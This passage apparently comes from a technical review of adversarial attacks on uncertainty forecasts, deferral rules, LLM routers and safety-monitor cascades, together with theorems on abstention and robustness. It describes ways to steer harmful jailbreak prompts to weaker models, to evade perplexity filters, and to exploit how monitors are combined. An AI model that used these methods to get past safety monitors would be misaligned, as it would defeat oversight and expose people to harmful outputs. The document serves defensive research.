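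Ledda and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with 23 adversarially trained classifiers, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Their white-box attacks tried either to lower or raise the classifier's uncertainty on every image, without using the true labels.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect some protection. Take a problem with two classes, and let z be the true probability of one class for a given input. Let β be the amount by which an attacker can shift the classifier's probability. Ordinary training, with enough data, leads the classifier to report z. Adversarial training leads it to report

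α = z − β × (2z − 1).

If z is 90% and β is 0.2, the classifier outputs 74%. Because it has learned to give lower confidence, an attacker who wants it to look certain has to raise that confidence by more. Raising its uncertainty is also harder, because a two-class classifier is most uncertain on the boundary between the two answers, and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach.

The calibration results partly agree. Before the attack, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers were underconfident. After an attack meant to make them overconfident, only five had become overconfident, none by more than 6 percentage points. Four of the eight ImageNet classifiers became clearly overconfident. In the worst case, a classifier's confidence went from within about a point of its accuracy to 28 points above it.

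However, one of the classifiers whose uncertainty moved least under attack was already underconfident, with confidence 39 points below its accuracy before any attack. With a fixed threshold, it would have sent many correct answers to reviewers, which is what an attacker trying to overwhelm them wants. The operator could recalibrate it with temperature scaling, but spreading out its confidence scores would probably also let an attacker shift them further.

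Small changes in uncertainty can also reorder inputs when their scores are close together. Ledda and colleagues tested ranking by mixing 800 images from unfamiliar classes with 8,000 familiar ones and checking whether the unfamiliar images had higher uncertainty. When they altered the unfamiliar images to lower their uncertainty, the AUROC of five classifiers fell from 0.816–0.836 to 0.642–0.676. A sixth, which had the highest AUROC before the attack, fell from 0.840 to 0.348, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

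For most of these classifiers, the defence therefore preserved part of the signal. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that even small changes to unfamiliar images could make an undefended classifier's predictions on them look more certain than those on any familiar image. Ledda and colleagues warn that their attacks were not exhaustive. They mark as unreliable the results for the classifier that appeared most robust, because its design is known to hinder the kind of attack they used.

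They know of only one earlier study, by Obadinma and colleagues in 2024, that proposed defences specifically for confidence. One of the study's two defences trains the classifier on attacks that target its calibration instead of its answers.

### Steering a deferral rule

A deferral rule chooses among several agents, which gives an attacker more options than a confidence score, which is used only to decide whether to trust a single model. Montreuil and colleagues tested deferral rules on CIFAR-100 with a main model that was right on 61.0% of the images and three simulated experts that were right on 53.9%, 45.1% and 5.8%.

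The attacker had full access to the deferral rule and knew which expert was weak. One attack tried to send each image to any agent that would do worse on it, and the others tried to send every image to a chosen expert. The researchers ran similar attacks on a system with a main model and two experts, using Pascal VOC, a test of finding and labelling objects in photographs. The table gives accuracy for CIFAR-100 and mean average precision for Pascal VOC. Mean average precision is a score out of 100 that rises when a system finds more objects and labels them correctly. The researchers' defence, SARD, trains the rule to keep its scores steady when an input changes slightly.

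| | CIFAR-100, ordinary rule | CIFAR-100, SARD | Pascal VOC, ordinary rule | Pascal VOC, SARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8 | 67.0 | 44.4 | 43.9 |
| Sent to any worse agent | 17.2 | 49.8 | 9.7 | 39.0 |
| Steered to expert 1 | 54.4 | 62.4 | 17.4 | 39.7 |
| Steered to expert 2 | 45.4 | 62.1 | 20.4 | 39.5 |
| Steered to expert 3 | 13.4 | 64.8 | – | – |
| Main model alone, no attack | 61.0 | 61.0 | 39.5 | 39.5 |

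When an attack steered CIFAR-100 images to either of the two better experts, the ordinary system was about as accurate as that expert alone, so the rule was probably sending nearly every image to that expert. The attack that chose a bad agent for each image separately lowered accuracy much more, because an expert who is good overall is still bad at some classes.

SARD recovered most of the loss, at a cost of 5.8 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. But its 49.8% under attack is below the 61.0% of the main model without any deferral. If an attacker alters a share a of the images, the expected accuracies are

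ordinary rule: 72.8 − 55.6a

SARD: 67.0 − 17.2a

main model alone: 61.0.

The ordinary rule is best if the attacker alters fewer than about 15% of the images. SARD is best between 15% and 35%, and above 35% the operator should stop deferring. This comparison favors the main model because it assumes that nobody attacks the model itself.

On Pascal VOC, the defence barely reduced performance. Under attack, SARD scored about the same as the main model alone, which suggests that its rule mostly chose that model. In a third test, on house prices, the ordinary rule's typical error rose from 0.17 to as much as 0.41, while SARD's stayed between 0.17 and 0.18.

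All these figures measure only the harm from choosing the wrong agent, because the agents judged the original images. In a real system, the altered input would normally also reach the chosen agent and might mislead it. A safety monitor reading an altered message could therefore do worse than these results suggest.

### Raising a router's costs

The closest evidence on pre-run forecasters comes from language-model routers, which, like assessors, forecast from text alone. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) attacked four open-source routers that sent about half of ordinary queries to the strong model. The attacker wanted the strong model to answer every query.

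With full access to a router's scores, the attackers found modifications that worked on almost any query. Averaged over four routers and three sets of questions, one such modification sent to the strong model about 94% of the queries that would have gone to the weak one. When the attackers could develop the modification only on a different router, the average was still about 70%.

The strong model usually answered the altered queries normally. On school mathematics, the answers improved because more of them came from the strong model. With one router, accuracy rose from 46% to 64%. A change to a query can therefore make the forecast wrong while the model that receives the query still answers it normally.

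Shafran and colleagues also tried the modifications on commercial services in 2024, without any access to their internals. They used 72 open-ended questions.

- Unify had sent 49% of the unaltered questions to GPT-4o. The attack moved 79 to 91% of the rest there and raised the total cost by a factor of about 1.7.
- NotDiamond already sent 82% of the questions to GPT-4o, and the attack moved only 15 to 21% of the others.
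- OpenRouter sent nearly all the questions to a less expensive model. Nine of the 40 modifications moved every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and the rest did nothing.

This kind of attack mainly wastes the operator's money and reviewers' time, since the attacker's escalated messages still get a more careful check. Anthropic's cascade with a probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to its second stage. If an attacker who sent 10% of the traffic could get all of their exchanges escalated, that share would rise to about 15% and the second stage would cost nearly three times as much.

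### Steering harmful requests to the weaker model

Moving queries from the strong model to the weak one is more dangerous than the reverse, and it was harder. Shafran and colleagues succeeded for 9 to 80% of queries on three of the routers, depending on the router and the questions. On the fourth, a fine-tuned language model, they moved at most 5%, and the attack often sent queries to the strong model instead.

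Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RerouteGuard* that this happens because altering a query tends to make it look more complex, and queries that look complex go to the strong model. If forecasters for safety monitors behave the same way, attackers will find it easier to lower a monitor's predicted reliability on a message than to raise it.

Zhang and colleagues used the same four routers to test whether rerouting helps people get harmful answers. Their 250 prompts were 50 harmful requests, each asked directly and in four kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o, the strong model, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and Mixtral-8x7B, the weak model, to 76%. The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer when a router chose the model.

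| How the router estimates difficulty | No attack | Attacker sees the router's scores | Attacker has no access to the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned match between query and model | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Results on similar past queries | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Small text classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

On the most vulnerable router, the share of prompts sent to the weak model rose from 50% to 96%, and the rate of harmful answers rose almost to the weak model's own rate. The fine-tuned language model resisted the attacker who saw its scores but did worse against the one who was supposed to know nothing about it. The second attacker did have some information, because the method used all four tested routers to select example queries.

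Much of the harm came from routing itself. If every prompt had gone to GPT-4o, 10.4% would have received harmful answers. The most vulnerable router raised that rate by 32 percentage points before any attack, and the attack added another 31. A designer could limit the damage by never sending a sensitive request to a model that is unsafe on its own.

These routers chose which model would answer, and a router that chooses a monitor could fail in the same way. RouteGuard, for example, selects specialist guards and can run none of them. Shafran and colleagues mention that rerouting could help harmful content evade a system made of specialist classifiers, but they left testing this to future work.

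### Detecting altered queries

An operator can try to filter out altered queries before they reach the router. Shafran and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. The altered queries looked unnatural, and in one example the filter caught 97% of them while flagging 3% of ordinary queries.

When the attacker was then allowed to take the filter into account, the filter caught none of the new queries in that example at the same threshold. Averaged over ten modifications for each router, the filter's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.71 on mathematics questions and close to 0.5 on the other two sets. The filter did make the attack somewhat less effective, reducing the average share of queries that the attacker could move to the strong model from 94% to 81%.

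In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang and colleagues present a detector that learns to tell altered queries from ordinary ones by comparing them in pairs. They report that it detected 100% of existing rerouting attacks, with an average false-positive rate below 2.5%. The detector, also called RerouteGuard, is unrelated to RouteGuard's specialist guards.

The attack methods behind that figure come from earlier papers, so they could not have been designed to evade this detector. The perplexity filter also looked very good until attackers allowed for it, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how well the detector would work against attackers who adapt to it. If one query in 1,000 is altered, the 2.5% false positive rate means about 25 false alarms for every attack the detector catches.

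Another option is to set a stricter threshold for users whose queries go to the strong model unusually often. Shafran and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around this by opening new accounts, and that some users simply ask hard questions.

### Certificates in a cascade

Some image classifiers come with a certificate, a proof that no change up to a given size can alter their answer on a particular input. Certificates can be used to control a cascade, in which the first classifier answers if it can certify its answer and otherwise passes the input to the next one. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022), Mangal and colleagues showed that the certificates do not hold for the cascade as a whole.

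Suppose the first classifier cannot certify its answer on an image, so the second one answers "unsafe" and certifies that. On a slightly different image, the first classifier may be able to certify "safe", and the cascade then returns "safe" without consulting the second classifier. Both certificates are correct, since neither classifier changed its own answer, but the cascade's answer changed because a different classifier gave it.

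A system with several monitors therefore needs a certificate for the rule that chooses which monitor to run, as well as one for each monitor. The rule's certificate must cover every change that could route the input to a different monitor.

### From images and routers to safety monitors

None of the experiments above attacked a forecaster trained on a guard model's errors, so they cannot show how far such a forecaster's AUROC would fall. They do suggest which features would make it more or less vulnerable.

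Small changes are harder to make to text than to images, because changing a word may change the meaning of a sentence, while a pixel can change by an amount too small to see. The router experiments show that the discreteness of text does not by itself prevent attacks. An attacker also doesn't have to keep changes to text small, and can rewrite a request completely, translate it or split it over several messages, as long as the model can still interpret what it is being asked to do. This is a problem for defences such as SARD, which train a rule to be steady within a fixed distance of each input, because that distance has no obvious equivalent for messages.

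The finding that confidence is easier to corrupt than accuracy applies only when the attacker wants to hide a mistake the monitor has already made, or to make a correct verdict look doubtful. If the monitor would have blocked the message, the attacker has to change the verdict first. Lowering the monitor's estimate of harm from 90% to 40% produces a miss, but an operator who reviews uncertain verdicts would still catch it. The attacker has to lower the estimate further, perhaps to 2%, before the miss looks reliable. A forecaster based on the monitor's confidence therefore makes the attack harder, but the attacker can keep lowering the same estimate and needs no separate method.

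The SelectiveNet result suggests that a probe on the monitor's internal state may not be harder to fool than the monitor's final score. SelectiveNet trains its rejection output together with the classifier, on shared internal features, and an attack aimed at the classifier's confidence also defeated the rejection output. A probe trained afterwards, like Sandoval and Topcu's, still relies on the guard's features, so a message that makes the guard represent a harmful request as harmless could mislead both the guard and the probe.

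A forecaster built on a different model would share fewer of the monitor's weaknesses. Galil and El-Yaniv measured something similar with a group of five ResNet50 networks, whose AURC was 0.064 before any attack. An attack that changed the input by 0.5% raised the AURC to 0.279 when it was developed on other ResNet50 networks, and to 0.182 when it was developed only on other designs. The difference in design cut the increase by almost half, but the AURC still nearly tripled.

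On ordinary traffic, Sandoval and Topcu's forecasters caught far fewer misses when they used word counts, which are independent of the guard, instead of the guard's internal state. An operator may have to choose between a forecaster that finds more of the monitor's ordinary mistakes and one that is less likely to fail along with the monitor under attack, or pay to run both.

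## What can be proved about forecasts against an adversary

An experiment only tests the attacks somebody tried, while a proof can cover every attack of a given kind. Two theorems bear on forecasts for monitors, and at first they seem to disagree. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that letting a classifier reject suspicious inputs makes it at most about twice as robust. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that such a classifier can keep its error rate low even when an all-powerful attacker chooses the inputs.

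### Robust risk with and without rejection

Tramèr's attacker starts from an ordinary input x with true label y and changes it into another input x̂. The change can have any form, but its size is at most ε under some measure of distance d. For images, d might be the largest change in any pixel's brightness. For text, it might be the number of words replaced. The robust risk of a classifier f is the chance that such an attacker can cause an error:

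R_adv(ε) = P[f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε].

A detector is a classifier that can also answer "reject". Its robust risk is

R_det(ε) = P[f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor "reject" for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε].

Rejecting a changed input counts as a success, but rejecting the original x counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would have zero risk.

A monitor that uses a forecast to decide when to abstain is a detector in this sense. The definition covers forecasts made before, during or after the run, because the monitor's score and internal state are functions of the input.

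### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved that one can turn any detector with robust risk β at distance ε into a classifier that never rejects and has robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on the input x̂ and returns the detector's label if it accepts x̂. Otherwise, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input. If it finds none, it guesses a label.

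This works when the detector handles an ordinary input x robustly, meaning that it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other input within distance ε of x. An attacker then moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂. The search always succeeds because x is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector's label for it is also correct.

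The same thing happens when inputs are numbers on a line. In this example, ordinary harmless inputs are at most 2, ordinary harmful ones are at least 4, and the detector rejects everything in between. An attacker who can move an input by up to 1.9 can get it rejected but not mislabelled. The new classifier looks for an accepted input within 0.95 of the one it receives and uses that input's label. If the attacker moves a harmful input from 4 to 3.1, the only accepted inputs in range are those from 4 to 4.05, so the classifier calls it harmful. The classifier withstands moves of up to 0.95, half of what the detector could withstand.

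Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The converse also holds. If a classifier is robust at distance ε/2, then rejecting every input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at distance ε. Suppose this detector accepted a wrong label for some x̂ within ε of x. The classifier would then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x and x̂. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is correct by assumption. The detector loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs because it rejects those near the boundary between two labels.

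### An audit of 14 detectors

Neither construction is practical, because searching all inputs near x̂ takes far too long when the detector is a neural network. Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible. If a detector is as good as its developers report, a slow classifier exists that is equally good at half the distance and needs no more training data. Tramèr can therefore compare the reported result with the best known classifiers.

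Tramèr did this for 14 detectors of manipulated images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than the best one known in 2022. One detector from 2019 had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10, while the best known classifier reached 30% at half the distance. For another, Tramèr added the rates of ordinary errors (5%), missed attacks (19%) and false rejections (20%), which left a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best known classifier reached 10% at half that distance. For another of the 12, the gap was only two percentage points.

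Most of the developers had tested their detectors against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks. Detectors with mathematically proven robustness fit the theorem much better. One had a proven robust accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10, and the best comparable classifier had 39% at half the distance.

### What this means for a forecaster

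Suppose a company reports that its monitor and forecaster together withstand any replacement of up to ten words by synonyms in 95% of messages. By the theorem, a monitor without a forecaster could withstand any replacement of up to five words in 95% of messages, given the same training data and a lot of computation. If nobody has come close to building such a monitor, the company has probably tested its system only against weak attacks. A forecaster can at most double the size of the change a system withstands, so it cannot make robustness easy to achieve. This parallels the result that, without an adversary, perfectly forecasting a monitor's errors is equivalent to knowing the true labels.

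The theorem applies only to changes of bounded size, and the measure of size must satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof uses when it adds ε/2 and ε/2. Tramèr notes that the theorem therefore doesn't cover stickers placed on an image, whose size people usually measure by the number of neighbouring pixels covered. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites a harmful request from scratch.

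The theorem also counts every rejection of an ordinary input as an error. If a monitor abstains on 30% of ordinary messages, its robust risk is at least 30%, and the theorem implies only a classifier that may be wrong 30% of the time. Such a monitor wouldn't be a breakthrough in robustness, but an operator with plenty of reviewers might be happy with it. The theorem is most restrictive for systems that rarely abstain on ordinary traffic, the kind most operators want.

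Finally, the theorem does not account for computation time. If each word of a 100-word message had ten synonyms, there would be about 7.5 trillion ways to replace exactly five words, so the slow classifier would be impractical. A fast detector might therefore exist where no equally robust fast classifier does. Tramèr doubts that this matters much for images, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than of computing power.

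Other results do take computation into account. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares attackers and defenders when one side's computing budget is roughly the square of the other's. It proves that every classification task learnable within a suitable budget has either a single attack that fools all weaker defenders or a defence that withstands all weaker attackers. The defence may flag inputs, but its flag rate only has to differ between attacks and ordinary inputs, so an operator could learn that an attack was under way without learning which messages belonged to it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models no efficient filter can tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones.

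### Abstaining after seeing the whole batch

Goldwasser and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the classifier and the training data, and can replace any number of test inputs with others, however different. If the classifier must always answer, the attacker can make it wrong every time by repeatedly submitting one input that it misclassifies.

Their solution is to look at all the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject. A thousand near-copies of one message are suspicious as a group, even if each looks normal on its own.

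The algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a fixed family of possible labelling rules and assumes the true rule is one of them. It picks a rule h that fits all the labelled training examples. It then searches the family for another rule that also fits them all but disagrees with h on as many inputs in the test batch as possible. If the two rules disagree on more than a fraction ε of the batch, Rejectron rejects those inputs and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. Otherwise it stops and uses h to label every input it has not rejected.

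This limits the errors because the true rule is always among those the search considers. If h were wrong on still-trusted inputs making up more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and Rejectron would not have stopped. Rejectron is also unlikely to reject many ordinary test inputs, because it never rejects a training example and ordinary test inputs come from the same population as the training examples.

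How many depends on the family's VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible its rules are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the rules can give every possible combination of labels. For intervals on a line, d is 2, because an interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

With n labelled training examples and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that Rejectron trusts and mislabels and the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects are both at most

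ε* = √((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ).

The second share refers to the inputs that would have arrived if the attacker had not interfered. The table shows this bound for δ = 1%.

| Examples (n) | d = 2 | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6% | 54% | no guarantee |
| 1 million | 0.9% | 6.5% | 65% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.4% |

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound requires four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better for every family of rules, and that a large labelled training set cannot make up for a small test batch.

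An operator can choose a smaller ε to allow fewer errors, in exchange for more rejections. With a million examples and d = 2, limiting errors to 0.1% of the batch raises the bound on rejected ordinary inputs to 8.4%. That limit still allows up to 1,000 errors, so the guarantee is weak for an operator who fears a single catastrophic miss.

### An example with intervals

Suppose the inputs are numbers and the harmful ones are those in some unknown interval. The training data contain harmful examples from 4 to 6 and harmless ones up to 2 and from 8 upward. The interval must then begin between 2 and 4 and end between 6 and 8. If the learner declines to classify anything in those two gaps, it makes no errors, whatever the attacker sends. It also declines few ordinary inputs, because they rarely fall in gaps where a large training set has no examples.

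A new kind of attack is harder to handle, because the training data contain no example of it. Suppose all 1,000 training messages are harmless and spread evenly from 0 to 100, so h labels everything safe. A narrow harmful interval could lie between any two neighbouring training messages, so the learner would have to reject almost everything to be certain of making no errors.

Rejectron looks for crowded gaps instead. Suppose the next 1,000 messages consist of 900 ordinary ones, about one in each gap, and 100 harmful ones that the attacker has placed between 41.2 and 41.3. With ε set to 2%, Rejectron rejects that gap because it contains more than 20 test messages and no training messages. It accepts h's output elsewhere, because no other gap is so crowded. If the attacker had sent only 15 harmful messages, all 15 would have got through.

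Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They found a few letters that a classifier misread and made 3,000 barely changed copies of each. With a suitable threshold, this version rejected most of the copies but few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, which decides what to reject without looking at the test batch, failed on the copies.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

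A method can guarantee few errors and few rejections only if the labels almost always follow one rule in the family. If the best rule in the family disagrees with a share η of the labels, no method can in general keep both the error rate and the rejection rate below √(η/8). This limit is 5% when η is 2%, and 10% when η is 8%, which is how often GPT-5-Nano's policy labels differed from the human labels in one of Sandoval and Topcu's datasets.

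The family also has to be simple for the bound to be useful. With a million examples, the bound exceeds 100% for any VC dimension above about 24,000. The VC dimension of a neural network usually grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters, so the bound guarantees nothing for a guard model with a billion parameters. For a linear probe with 4,096 weights, the bound would be about 41%.

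Computation is another obstacle, because Rejectron must repeatedly find the best-fitting rule in the family, which is NP-hard even for some very simple families. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that the task is no easier when the learner can only accept or reject a batch as a whole, because any efficient method for doing so can be converted into an efficient method for individual inputs.

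Their result implies that both tasks are hard for halfspaces, rules that separate two labels with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. A linear probe is one such rule. The tasks are hard for the worst possible training data, but efficient methods exist for some regular distributions. Klivans and colleagues also found an efficient method for halfspaces that works with any training data if, before the test batch arrives, the learner can get labels for inputs it chooses. For a monitor, people would have to label messages written to test the boundary between safe and unsafe.

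This approach has so far worked badly with neural networks. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) found that URejectron, the version of Rejectron that needs no labels, could fail to reject images with tiny changes that caused large errors. In *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023), Palumbo, Guo and colleagues attacked URejectron on CIFAR-10 with a method designed for defences that use the test batch. URejectron's robust accuracy was 14.5%, compared with 63.4% for an adversarially trained classifier that rejected images near its decision boundary and did not use the test batch.

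Many monitors also have to return a result within seconds, before a large batch has arrived. An operator could run the method on each day's traffic to find suspicious clusters, but by then the system would already have answered the harmful requests.

### Abstaining one message at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must either label each input as it arrives or abstain. Most inputs come from a fixed population, but an attacker can insert others at any time, and the learner never finds out which ones. After each response, it sees the true label. Its total error is the number of wrong answers plus the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs, so there is no penalty for abstaining on the attacker's inputs.

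In the simplest case, every input above an unknown threshold is harmful. The learner tracks the highest input known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful, and it is never wrong because it abstains on anything in between. An attacker can keep aiming at this gap, but each attempt shrinks it. In any set of ordinary inputs, only the closest one on each side of the threshold can fall in the gap left by the others. After n ordinary inputs, the chance of abstaining on the next one is therefore at most about 2/n. Over T ordinary inputs, the expected number of abstentions is at most about 2 ln T, or 28 in a million inputs.

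Answering only when certain doesn't work for more complicated rules, such as those where harmful inputs can lie in several separate intervals. The learner can never rule out a small undiscovered interval, so it would keep abstaining. Goel and colleagues let the learner guess that a new input between two known inputs with the same label also has that label. With at most k intervals, it makes at most k mistakes, because each mistake reveals an undiscovered interval or gap.

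Their general method applies the same idea to any family with VC dimension d, if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. The learner measures its uncertainty by how many ways of labelling ordinary inputs are still possible, then calculates how much each of the two possible labels for the new input would reduce it. If neither label would reduce the uncertainty by more than 40%, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would reduce the uncertainty less. If that prediction is wrong, the true label reduces the uncertainty by more than 40%, so the learner can't make many mistakes.

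The number of mistakes grows in proportion to d² ln T, and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 6d. With d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 messages, d² ln T is about 1,400 and 6d is 60. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected inaccuracies in the proofs and extended the threshold example to noisy labels.

The general method works even if nobody labels the inputs on which the learner abstains, but it requires feedback whenever one of the learner's answers is wrong. In practice, reviewers usually label the messages on which the monitor abstains, while a miss may never be discovered. The threshold learner suits this situation better because it is always right when it answers and needs labels only for the messages in the gap.

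### The cost of not knowing ordinary traffic

When the ordinary distribution is unknown, Goel and colleagues could guarantee only a total error of about √T, up to a logarithmic factor, and only for a few simple families. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that an error of about √T is unavoidable for some families, even with a VC dimension of 1. For a million messages, √T is 1,000, while ln T is about 14.

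The proof divides the messages into about √T blocks. Each block covers one topic with about √T subtopics, only one of which is harmful. The learner can't tell which until a message about it arrives. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary traffic, and the attacker writes all the others in the same style. Whenever the learner abstains, the message has about a 1/√T chance of being ordinary. Whenever it answers "safe" on a subtopic it hasn't seen, it has a similar chance of missing a harmful message. Either choice adds roughly 1/√T expected mistakes per message, or roughly √T over all T messages.

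Edelman and Goel also found new methods for this situation. For rules that divide points in a plane with a straight line, the total error over T messages grows roughly as T^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms, or 10,000 for a million messages. That is a small share of the traffic, but this result is for two dimensions, and a guard model's internal state has thousands.

A monitor's operator is somewhere between these two cases. Past traffic is a good guide to what is common, but it may already contain attacks that nobody noticed. The method for known distributions also needs very precise information. Edelman and Goel estimate that a straightforward way of getting it from samples would require a number of samples that grows as T raised to a power proportional to d.

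### Why the theorems don't conflict

Tramèr's classifier searches by running a fixed detector on inputs that the attacker never sent. Rejectron can't serve as that detector because its rejections depend on the batch it has received. Tramèr's detector also has to accept an ordinary input, label it correctly, and make no mistake on any nearby input, however complicated the true rule is. Rejectron only has to keep the number of errors in a batch low, and its guarantee applies when the true rule comes from a simple family. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) states that a guarantee covering arbitrary changes in the inputs has to either assume some structure or allow abstaining on some inputs.

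A monitor for harmful requests needs to do well in both respects. Some attacks are unlike anything in ordinary traffic, and abstaining on them is easy to justify. Others differ from a harmless message by a few words. To answer the harmless message correctly and abstain on the harmful one, the system must distinguish between them, which is the monitor's original task.

Palumbo and colleagues combined the two approaches for changes of limited size. Their method trains on the unlabelled test inputs as well as the training data, then uses a version of Tramèr's converse to reject inputs close to a boundary. In theory, it can withstand changes three times as large as those withstood by a method that uses the test batch without rejecting anything, although it isn't guaranteed to find a suitable classifier. On CIFAR-10 it reached a robust accuracy of 73.9% against the strongest attack they tried.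 That is below the ceiling of about 79% implied by Tramèr's theorem and the best known classifiers, so the result is at least plausible.

### The price of rejecting harmless novelty

None of these guarantees charges the learner for rejecting a message that is new but harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues limit rejections only for inputs like those in the training data. For the test batch itself, the bound is

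share rejected ≤ share of ordinary inputs rejected + share of inputs replaced.

"Replaced" covers anything that differs from the old population, whether or not an attacker wrote it. If a company launches a tax assistant and 10% of its traffic is now about tax returns, the learner could reject all of those messages and still meet the guarantee. Goel and colleagues' learner is likewise not penalized for abstaining on inputs outside the ordinary distribution.

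Sending every unfamiliar message to reviewers takes up their time, even when most of the messages are harmless. Suppose a monitor receives a million messages a day, of which 20,000 are harmless but unfamiliar and 100 are attacks of an unfamiliar kind. If the monitor would miss half of those attacks, reviewing everything unfamiliar prevents 50 misses but requires 20,100 reviews. By Chow's rule, this is worthwhile if a miss is more than 402 times as bad as a review. With only one such attack a day, a miss would have to be about 40,000 times as bad.

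*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves a simple version of this trade-off. If a classifier's decision boundary stays fixed and the region where it abstains grows, its error rate under attack falls, because attacks that succeeded in the added region now fail. But the share of ordinary inputs without a correct answer rises, because the classifier now abstains on some that it used to get right. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it applies only when one abstention region contains the other. A better forecaster, which abstains in a different region, could lower both rates.

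Abstaining can also harm some groups of people more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system may abstain more often on groups that are underrepresented in its training data, and that developers may use abstention as an excuse not to collect better data. If a monitor has seen few messages in some dialect, its forecaster may treat every message in that dialect as unfamiliar, and the people who write them will wait longer for answers or have their messages blocked.

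## Using a forecast that an adversary may steer

An operator who expects attacks cannot count on a forecast staying accurate, but can limit the damage from a wrong one. That damage depends mostly on whether the operator uses the forecast to cancel a check, to choose between two monitors, or only to add a check.

### Three uses of one forecast

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 harmful messages to choose from. Monitor 1 misses 200 of them (the set M₁), Monitor 2 misses 100 (the set M₂), and 50 are in both sets. Let R be the set of messages forecast to have a low risk of error.

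In some systems, a message with a favourable forecast skips the only check. Monitor 2 checks every message except those in R, so the system misses every message in M₂ or R. If the attacker can get a favourable forecast for every message, all 1,000 get through.

In others, the forecast chooses between the monitors. Monitor 1 handles the messages in R, and monitor 2 handles the rest. An attacker who can steer the forecast both ways can send a message to whichever monitor misses it, which makes 250 messages usable. The operator would do better running either monitor alone on every message.

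The forecast can also be used only to decide whether to add a second check. Monitor 1 always runs, monitor 2 also runs if the forecast is unfavourable, and an alarm from either blocks the message. A harmful message gets through only if monitor 1 misses it and monitor 2 either misses it or doesn't run. Every such message is in M₁, so the attacker has at most 200 messages to use, whatever the forecast.

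| Use of the forecast | Messages missed | With the best forecast | With a forecast the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the only check | M₂ ∪ R | 100 | 1,000 |
| Choose between monitors | (M₁ ∩ R) ∪ (M₂ \ R) | 50 | 250 |
| Add a second check | M₁ ∩ (M₂ ∪ R) | 50 | 200 |

Rewording a message to steer the forecast does not get round this limit, because the reworded message also has to get past monitor 1.

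But the limit is only as good as monitor 1. If an operator already runs both monitors on everything and lets a forecast cancel monitor 2 to save money, the system has the same misses as one that starts with monitor 1 and lets the forecast add monitor 2. Misses could rise from 50 under the operator's old system to 200.

An alarm from either monitor must also be enough to flag the input. If monitor 2's verdict replaces monitor 1's, the attacker can again use the misses of both. Averaging the two scores, as Anthropic's cascade does, has a milder form of this problem, because a low second score can cancel a fairly high first one.

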